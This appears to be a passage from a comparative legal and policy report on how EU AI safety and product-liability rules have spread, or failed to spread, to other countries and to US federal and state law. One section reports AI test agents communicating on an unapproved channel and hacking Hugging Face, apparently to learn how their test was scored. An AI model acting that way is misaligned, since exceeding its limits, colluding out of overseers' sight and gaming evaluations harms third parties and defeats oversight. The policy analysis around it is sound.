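The Directive can make a company liable for failing to provide a safety update, so updates are the most likely way for the Directive to make products safer abroad. Once the app's maker has fixed the dosing error that injured the woman in Lyon, the same fix works in Toronto and Osaka. App stores list the versions of each app, so a researcher could check whether makers support old versions for longer after December 2026, and in which countries.

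Any such study would have to separate the Directive's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, names the lack of a suitable control group as a main difficulty in studying the GDPR, which reached websites everywhere at once. The 2024 Directive may be easier to study because the national laws that implement it start on different dates. Researchers could compare products sold in Germany, which passed its law in time, with those sold in Austria, which is late, but this wouldn't work if companies make one European version from the start.

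EU safety rules may also help injured people abroad win cases under their own law. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If the developer of the app's underlying model had assessed the risk of dosing errors for the AI Office, a patient injured in California could ask the court for that assessment. It would help her show carelessness if the developer had known about the error and released the model anyway.

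## AI laws passed or dropped outside the EU since 2024

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, and the minister for AI said later that year that he would not reintroduce it in full. Without a Canadian law requiring safety testing, Canadians benefit from European testing only as long as developers choose to extend it to them.

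A survey by CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, found that only Peru, Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act. Peru had two AI laws and seventeen bills that echoed the European model, but analysts doubted that it had the regulators to enforce them. Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland had chosen lighter rules. Norway is adopting the AI Act through its EEA membership, so it is not evidence of voluntary copying. Even counting Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which passed AI laws after the survey, the list of countries with similar frameworks is short.

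### Six countries on the same points

| Country | Status | Risk tiers | General-purpose or generative AI | Largest penalty | Liability rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed December 2024, in force since January 2026 | One regulated tier, "high-impact" | Labels on generated content; safety duties above 10^26 training operations | ₩30 million (about €20,000) | None |
| Japan | Passed May 2025, fully in force since September 2025 | None | Voluntary guidelines | None | None |
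| Vietnam | Passed December 2025, with effect from March 2026 | High, medium and low | Labels on generated content | Administrative fines or prosecution | Users of high-risk systems pay even if they followed the rules |
| Kazakhstan | Signed November 2025, with effect from January 2026 | High, medium and minimal, plus bans | Labels on generated content | Administrative fines | General civil law applies |
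| Brazil | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, still in the lower house in November 2026 | High, plus bans on "excessive" risk | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | R$50 million (about €8 million) per breach | Existing codes apply, with help on proof |
| Canada | Lapsed January 2025 | One regulated tier, "high-impact" | Amendments proposed in 2023 would have added duties | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | None |

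Risk tiers have spread furthest. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Brazil all sort AI systems by the harm they could do, and some of the details also look European. The Brazilian Senate's text bans analyzing someone's personality to judge how likely they are to commit a crime, according to Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's outline of the bill. The AI Act has a similar ban, and it is so specific that the two legislatures probably didn't think of it independently.

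The AI laws in Vietnam and Kazakhstan fit the blueprint channel better than market pull, which is a poor explanation because neither country sells much AI to Europe. In the blueprint channel, a government borrows a foreign text because it seems useful or respectable.

Large fines have hardly spread. Under the AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for using a banned practice. The same company could pay at most about €8 million for one breach under Brazil's bill and €20,000 in South Korea. Canada's bill, which lapsed, had fines roughly on the European scale.

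### South Korea: similar categories, few inspections

South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring, lending and energy supply. An insulin app would probably qualify. If so, its maker would have to tell patients they were using high-impact AI, plan for its risks, keep people in charge of it and explain its results as far as technically feasible.

This resembles the AI Act's list of duties for high-risk systems, but enforcement differs. In the EU, AI in a medical device will usually need an outside body's approval before sale once the postponed duties apply. According to CEPA, a South Korean developer only files a risk review with the Ministry of Science and ICT, and outside certification is voluntary. Korean officials mostly act after a system is on the market, when they can demand changes or impose the small fines in the table. The South Korean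 law doesn't ban any use of AI. Medical-device law may still require an approval for the insulin app, but the AI law doesn't add another.

South Korea seems to have taken the idea of a high-risk category from Europe and the threshold for its duties on the largest models from the United States. The South Korean government set that threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the AI Act's figure. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, also used 10^26, as does California's law on frontier developers. Ben Crum's account of experimentalist governance predicts this kind of mixture.

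South Korea had copied far more of REACH, the EU's chemicals law, including the duty to register chemicals already on sale. Two differences may explain why it copied less of the AI Act. Korean exporters had already paid for European chemical dossiers, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun when South Korea's parliament voted on its own AI law. South Korea also has its own AI developers, such as Naver and LG, and wants more of them. CEPA notes that the Korean law comes with tax breaks and research funds meant to build national champions.

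The law took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after that. No company can have paid a fine yet, and it is too early to tell whether the lighter system changes what developers do.

### Japan: promotion without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and directs the state to support research, computing capacity and training. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. If someone uses AI in a way that infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and then offer guidance or advice. The act has no risk tiers or fines.

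If the insulin app injured several people in Osaka, officials could investigate and advise the developer to change it. A developer that ignored the advice would risk bad publicity and perhaps trouble under medical-device law, but no penalty under Japan's AI law. Such advice may have more influence in Japan than elsewhere because companies there have long followed informal guidance from ministries. It probably has less influence on a foreign developer with no office in the country.

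Japan's government also wanted domestic rules that fit the international code it was promoting. As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan had launched the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A law with European-style inspections would have gone well beyond that code.

This fits most of Japan's record. Japan changed its privacy law to win an EU adequacy decision, but it kept its own approach to regulating chemicals, where copying the EU earned no reward. Copying the AI Act earns none either. Product liability is the exception, where Japan copied the 1985 Directive after nine years. At that pace, a Japanese law based on the AI Act would arrive in 2033, so the present law does not rule one out.

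### Liability: one law in force and one bill

Of the six, only Vietnam has enacted its own rule on who pays when AI causes harm. A business that uses a high-risk system must compensate an injured person even if it operated the system as the law requires. It can then recover the money from the developer if their contract allows it.

Vietnam's Civil Code explains the rule well enough without European influence. It already makes the owners of dangerous things, such as motor vehicles and explosives, pay for harm even when they are not at fault, and excuses them only in narrow circumstances such as an unavoidable event. The 2024 Directive is an unlikely source because it makes the manufacturer liable, not the business that uses the product. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution is a closer match because in it Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

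Brazil is the better test because its senators considered a European liability rule and removed it. In 2022, a commission of jurists working for the Senate drafted the text that became Bill 2338/2023. Providers and operators of high-risk systems would have paid for harm regardless of fault, each in proportion to its part in causing it. For other systems, courts would have presumed that the defendant was at fault. Calderonio (2024), in *The state of the art of the Brazilian Bill on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the European Parliament's resolution heavily influenced these rules. The EU never adopted the rule the jurists borrowed.

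The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 mostly refers people to existing law. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, sets out how it works:

- A consumer sues under the Consumer Defence Code, which already makes manufacturers pay for defects without fault.
- Anyone else sues under the Civil Code or a special statute. The judge decides which liability regime applies by considering the system's autonomy, its level of risk and who is involved.
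- In either case the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the injured person is at a serious disadvantage, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome.

A woman in São Paulo injured by the insulin app would gain little from the first rule, because she already has a strict liability claim. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system would fall under the second rule and could not know in advance whether he had to prove carelessness.

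The third rule counts as independent convergence on the scale of outcomes. It closely resembles the 2024 Directive's presumption for cases in which proof is excessively difficult, and both texts date from late 2024, but Brazil's 2018 data protection law already allowed judges to reverse the burden when proof was excessively burdensome, in nearly the same words. The bill turns that option into a duty and applies it to AI. The jurists' draft would have counted as a copied principle.

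Legal scholars disagree about whether the Senate's version is worse than the jurists' version. Calderonio supports the Senate's version because the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and a judge who knows the facts can tell which. Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, thinks the Senate's version "states the obvious" and leaves courts to build the law case by case. She argues that the jurists' version gave developers a reason to assess risks in advance, and that without criteria for "excessively burdensome", victims who can afford experts will do best.

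One of her examples supports her argument about the drawbacks of waiting for courts. A voice actor sued over a shopping centre's advertising campaign, claiming it used an AI imitation of his voice. The trial judge dismissed the case because the voice was AI-generated. In October 2024 the São Paulo appeal court overturned that ruling and ordered experts to compare the voices, which gave the actor only the right to have his evidence examined. Still, a strict liability rule limited to high-risk systems might not have helped him, because a speech-generation tool is not obviously high-risk.

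Mulholland suspects that the Senate's choice served companies opposed to stricter liability. She infers this from the text and cites no record of lobbying, though CEPA reports that industry had weakened some of the bill's high-risk provisions.

The Senate loosened the safety rules, for example by making the preliminary risk assessment optional, but kept the European risk tiers. It dropped the European structure for liability altogether. This is what one would expect if safety rules spread more easily than liability rules, although one bill is weak evidence for a general claim.

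### Brazil's bill in the lower house

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill unanimously and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with the deputy responsible for the text that the final report would come on 19 May 2026 and the vote on 27 May, but neither happened. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that by June Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate before going further. The committee's report was still outstanding at the time of a hearing in August (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026).

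The law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes Brazil's lack of an AI law to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the October elections. The government complicated matters in December 2025 by introducing a second bill to set up the supervisory system under the data protection authority. A Chamber committee approved a separate bill on consumers' rights, including human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

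Brazil's main AI bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described the bill's plan to make AI developers pay rights holders. The EU AI Act requires only a copyright policy, so Brazil's senators went further than the EU on this point. The Chamber can still change the bill, and could restore the jurists' liability rules.

### Why close copies are rare

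The most convincing explanation is the length and complexity of the AI Act, which has 113 articles, compared with 22 in the 1985 Directive. Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin whom CEPA cites, complains of a "patchwork effect" because the Act combines product-safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Ben Crum adds that it contains two systems of supervision. National authorities mostly police the high-risk uses, which 44 of the articles cover, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models, a category lawmakers added after ChatGPT appeared. Much of the detail is left to technical standards that European bodies have to write. A foreign parliament that copied the articles would still need standards, inspectors and something like the AI Office.

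The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document and assess them before the first sale, which is a heavy burden for a start-up. Governments that expect AI to do more good than harm have less reason to accept that burden than they had with privacy or competition law, where most already agreed on the problem.

The EU's delay of its own high-risk duties and the Trump administration's opposition to European digital rules could both make a government hesitate, but the timing makes them weak explanations for what happened in Brazil, South Korea and Canada. Brazil's Senate weakened its bill on 10 December 2024, South Korea's parliament passed its light version on 26 December, and Canada's bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, all before Trump returned to office and many months before the Commission proposed the delay. Lawmakers may have anticipated pressure from the Trump administration,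 which has tied its position closely to the interests of American technology companies. But Vietnam and Kazakhstan adopted risk tiers late in 2025, when that pressure and the doubts about the EU timetable were both well known.

Brazil's senators learned from European criticism of EU laws as well as from the laws themselves. The statement accompanying the Senate's final changes cited the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which criticised the burden of EU technology rules.

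Marco Almada and Anca Radu point to competition from international texts. The EU legislated before the Hiroshima process, the OECD's work on AI risk and the Council of Europe's convention were settled, so governments had several models to choose from. This explanation fits Japan and also Switzerland, which chose the convention over the AI Act. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and all the EU states supported a declaration on AI that covered many of the AI Act's concerns without mentioning the Act.

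### Borrowing in parts

It may be better to look for borrowed elements of the AI Act than for close copies. Musthafa and Arundhati argue in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* that the Act is already influencing other countries, some of which have adopted its provisions into their own law, and that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has built elements of it into its policy documents. Those documents commit governments to cooperation but do not bind companies, so they are weak evidence on their own. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, is stronger evidence because it then passed a law.

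Crum expects countries to copy the AI Act's most specific rules, such as its bans, but not its procedures. The six countries mostly fit this prediction. They have taken up risk tiers, bans and labels for AI-generated content, and have mostly left out approval before sale and fines linked to turnover. The labels are the least reliable sign of European influence, since California and China also have rules on disclosing AI.

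Copying only parts of the EU's AI Act gives injured people less than it may appear to. Bans and labels are easy to write into a statute, but the Act protects patients mainly through the testing and records that a regulator can demand, and governments that copy from it tend to leave out the outside checks.

### Rules that poorer countries cannot use

ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls the spread of EU digital law "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries copy rules their regulators cannot enforce and their companies cannot afford to follow, and urges them not to adopt the AI Act wholesale.

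Most of the evidence comes from data protection. Kenya's data protection authority reported a 76% gap in its resources under the government's plan for 2022 to 2025. In 2022, Cape Verde's regulator issued more than 1,300 authorisations for sending data abroad and no fines. In Brazil, demand for privacy software grew after the country adopted a GDPR-style law, but by 2021 seventeen Western firms were selling it there, compared with four Brazilian firms.

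These examples make a fair case that a copied law needs a regulator with money and staff. The economic claims are weaker. ITIF cites a study in which data restrictions reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, so copying it cannot have caused most of that loss. The charge of coercion applies poorly to AI, because a government gains no market access by copying the AI Act. Without that benefit, a government would find an unsuitable copy harder to justify and easier to refuse.

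A country with few regulators can instead add rules to its existing supervision, as Brazil is doing while its AI bill is pending. Its telecoms agency has issued binding principles for operators that use AI. Since 26 August 2026, a Federal Council of Medicine resolution has prohibited AI systems from communicating diagnoses or treatment decisions directly to patients. A Brazilian clinic could therefore use the insulin app to advise its doctors, but a doctor would have to decide the dose.

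## The United States: AI liability and safety rules in Congress, the states and the courts

Most of the largest frontier AI developers are American, but Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety or on liability for harm that AI causes. Some states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and judges have begun to apply ordinary product liability law to chatbots. Any of these rules could resemble a European one without being based on it, so records of who drafted them, and from what sources, matter as much as their content in tracing European influence.

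### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

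Members of Congress responded quickly. On 23 July, a bipartisan group including Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" bill, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a response to the incident. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Several senators from both parties then called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models. They argued that liability would give those companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

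South Korea's chemical accidents had a similar effect before it copied REACH. An accident at home makes legislators want a law, but they still have to decide what to put in it. Korean legislators had a European text to copy, while American legislators had several domestic ones, some of which predated the break-in. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had backed a bipartisan draft in June because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos.

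### AI as a product in federal law

The AI LEAD Act is the nearest American counterpart to the 2024 Directive. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, after a hearing at which three parents testified about harm to their children. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but the bill would classify AI systems as products and add a federal right to sue. In a Senate Judiciary Committee press release, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the manufacturer.

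Suppose the insulin app injures a man in Fresno, California. The committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four claims he could bring against the developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and the sale of an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. For defective design, he would have to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. The last claim carries strict liability, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, so it comes closest to the Directive.

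The man in Fresno would get less help with proof than the woman in Lyon, since the burden of proof stays on him, but he would also need less, because American courts already let each side demand the other's documents. The bill restricts only "unconscionable" waivers of liability, whereas the Directive bans all of them. In other respects the bill is more generous to claimants. It would let state and federal attorneys general sue as well as injured people, and it would allow class actions. It would also cover harm that happened before it passed if the suit came afterwards, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks could be unfair to defendants. The Directive does not apply retroactively to products already on the market.

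The available evidence suggests that the bill has domestic origins. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, another law firm's commentary, traces it partly to a model product liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators. The bill would also require foreign AI providers to designate an agent, according to LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act*. This resembles the EU arrangement in which a company outside the EU may have an authorised representative inside it, but American law has long required foreign carmakers to designate an agent, so the drafters did not need a European model.

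The bill has been in the Senate Judiciary Committee since its introduction. Opponents include the libertarian magazine Reason, which argues in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the bill would set back American AI and the wider economy.

### Liability for what an agent does to a stranger

The liability proposals of late 2026 instead concern harm to third parties. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October, is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

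| | 2024 Directive | AI LEAD Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The manufacturer, including the developer of a component model | The developer, and a deployer that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system | The developer |
| Basis of the claim | A defect that caused the harm | Careless design, missing warnings, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect | An unintended action by a model against a third party |
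| Who benefits | Injured individuals | Injured individuals and classes, with attorneys general able to sue too | Third parties |
| Status in early December 2026 | Begins to apply to new products later in December 2026 | In committee | Discussion draft |

The Directive and the SAFE draft cover almost opposite cases. The Directive protects the woman in Lyon because she is a user of the insulin app, but a rule about third parties probably would not. Hugging Face has no claim under the Directive, which compensates only individuals. A rule like the one in the SAFE draft could give it a claim, although a rule that applied only to release would not cover an attack during testing.

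The difference suggests that the sponsors started from the American incident rather than the European text. It could also mean that the EU eventually copies the United States. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green MEP, wants an EU liability act that covers testing and development, and Jahangir reports that incidents with AI agents have revived the European debate. If Congress passed such a rule first, the EU would have an American law to work from.

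### Safety bills stricter than the EU's

Congress has two major proposals for frontier AI besides the SAFE draft. The FRONTIER Act dates from July 2026, when Trahan and the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin were among its sponsors. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues mention a liability regime only for the SAFE draft.

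FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations to check the models, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards.

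The SAFE draft would also allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A developer can release a general-purpose model in Europe without first asking the AI Office for permission, even if the model carries systemic risk. MONITOR and SAFE are stricter than the AI Act on this point, so diverging from the EU does not always mean weaker protection.

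The bills' chances of passing are harder to judge. As of September 2026, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement about what Congress should do. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Republican John Kennedy planned a kill-switch bill, and the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators did not expect any of these three proposals to advance (Stanciuc (2026), *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

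Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, since most sponsors of the strongest bills are Democrats, but a Republican president can still veto the bills. If the SAFE draft became law in mid-2027, its emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months later, around the end of 2028.

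### California's frontier law and the states that followed

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

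SB 53's requirements are close to those in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires a published method for managing risk and reports of serious incidents. Both build on the frameworks that developers began to publish voluntarily in 2023. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report discussed European rules among others, so the EU may have contributed to SB 53, but the law's threshold and definition of catastrophe are American. SB 53 looks mostly like independent convergence, with California and the EU both drawing on the developers' frameworks.

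The man in Fresno cannot sue under SB 53, although a developer's published framework could help him show that the developer knew about a risk.

New York's RAISE Act draws more clearly on an earlier law, California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and her office said the law built on California's framework. It takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By June 2026 Illinois had also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. State privacy laws had spread similarly, from one influential state to others.

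Colorado's law of May 2024 was closer to the EU's approach. It regulated "high-risk" AI systems that help make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care, and required developers and the businesses using their systems to assess and manage the risks. The AI Act uses the same term and lists many of the same areas. But Colorado's law covered only discrimination, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. A company that followed the rules was also presumed to have taken reasonable care, whereas the presumptions in the 2024 Directive favour the injured person.

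Of the American AI statutes, Colorado's is the most likely to have copied a principle from the AI Act. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it. Some months later, the EU began to postpone its own high-risk duties.

### State liability rules

States have changed liability law in smaller steps. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The insulin app's developer, if sued in Fresno, could not defend itself by arguing that its model came up with the wrong dose on its own. The preamble to the 2024 Directive contains a similar principle about unexpected behaviour. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue the operator of a companion chatbot if they are injured because the operator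 broke the law's safety rules.

The broadest proposals come from the Future of Life Institute, which published model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Under its strict liability bill, a frontier developer would be liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, injured people could sue individually or as a class for up to six years after discovering the injury. Developers could not avoid liability through waivers, forced arbitration or contracts that pass the cost to firms building on their models. A separate bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

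The second bill would do for frontier models much of what the Directive does for software. The institute also lobbies in Brussels, so its staff know the European text and could carry ideas between Europe and the United States. But it bases its case for strict liability on the American rule for ultra-hazardous activities such as blasting, which makes operators pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were. Unlike the Directive, the strict liability bill does not require a defect. It also would not help the man in Fresno, because a single overdose does not count as a catastrophe.

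### Attempts to override the states

Whether these state laws survive depends partly on Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Over the course of 2026, proposals in Congress moved away from overriding state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft included a duty of care for developers and would have overridden some state rules while letting states give more protection than the federal law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three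 years (Roll Call, 2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a September Senate draft still combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state laws. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

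The June draft also offers the best record of where federal legislators get their ideas. It would turn the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Siegmann and Anderljung noted that stricter Californian rules have become federal ones before, and AI seems to be following that pattern. One weakness of this evidence is that congressional offices write such FAQs to win votes, and in 2026 a sponsor had little to gain by crediting the EU.

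### How judges came to treat an app as a product

People injured by AI today depend on state courts and on federal courts applying state law. Strict liability began there, but judges developed it for products such as bottles and power tools and have long disagreed about whether it covers information or software.

In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled on a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate wild mushrooms. The court held in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. But the judges added that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. The 2024 Directive draws almost the same line, since it covers software but not information.

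In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling claims that social media apps had harmed children, declined to decide whether an app as a whole was a product under product liability law. She looked at each feature separately and let claims over some of them, such as inadequate parental controls, go ahead.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied this reasoning to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI personas. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as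 a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability principles to AI.

Conway also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the technology behind the app. The 2024 Directive makes the developer of an underlying model liable on the same ground. The man in Fresno could try the same argument against the company that supplied the insulin app's model.

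The ruling only let the case go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Such settlements compensate families but set no binding precedent for later claimants. Parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 on similar grounds, including strict liability for defective design.

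California law would already give the man in Fresno some of what the Directive gives the woman in Lyon. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, a claimant there who shows that a product's design caused his injury can make the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. He could demand the developer's test results before trial and find a lawyer who would work for a share of the award. Judging by the weak record of the 1985 Directive, finding such a lawyer matters more than the wording of the rule. But the man would have to convince a judge that the app was a product and that its advice was a matter of design, not merely information. In many other states he would also have to describe a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used.

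### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

The case seems to be about carelessness more than a defective product, since foreseeability and inadequate safeguards are the usual terms of a negligence claim. If it reaches judgment, a court may have to decide what precautions a developer should take while still testing a model, a question EU liability law does not answer. A California ruling would apply in the state where the largest American developers are based, and it would not be a result of European influence. The case could also end in a settlement that binds only OpenAI.

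### Trade threats and a licence by another name

The federal government has opposed European digital rules more openly than the states have. In January 2025 the Centre for European Reform predicted that American companies would have to accept EU rules, but that Trump might retaliate. In February he ordered officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burdened American companies. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened Mistral and other named European companies with fees and restrictions on their American business if the EU did not change course.

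These threats concern how the EU treats American firms and do not stop Congress from writing a similar law, but they make borrowing from Europe politically awkward in Washington. They may also have affected the European rules themselves, since Stanciuc reports that van Sparrentak urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump. Yet the Commission has opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents.

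The Trump administration has moved closer to controlling AI releases than its language suggests. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of frontier models and said it created no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a way to formalise this. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The EU's Code of Practice also asks its signatories for independent evaluation, but nothing suggests that the White House took the idea from there.

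### What the developers want

The theory of the Brussels Effect predicts that developers already complying with the EU's testing rules will ask for similar rules at home. Anthropic has done something similar, using California's rules as a template. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that the company circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

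Those numbers come from SB 53, not from the AI Act. The draft would also override some state laws and let developers pay the evaluators who check them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Safety advocates objected. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

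After the break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks. This is more surprising, because developers have the strongest reason to resist liability at home. However, such a framework could also limit what they owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 ensured that victims of a nuclear accident would receive some money, but it also capped what operators would owe. A similar AI framework could suit developers better than a series of jury trials. Altman's remark is therefore weak evidence against the prediction that companies will accept safety duties more readily than uncapped strict liability.

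### Divergence or a separate route

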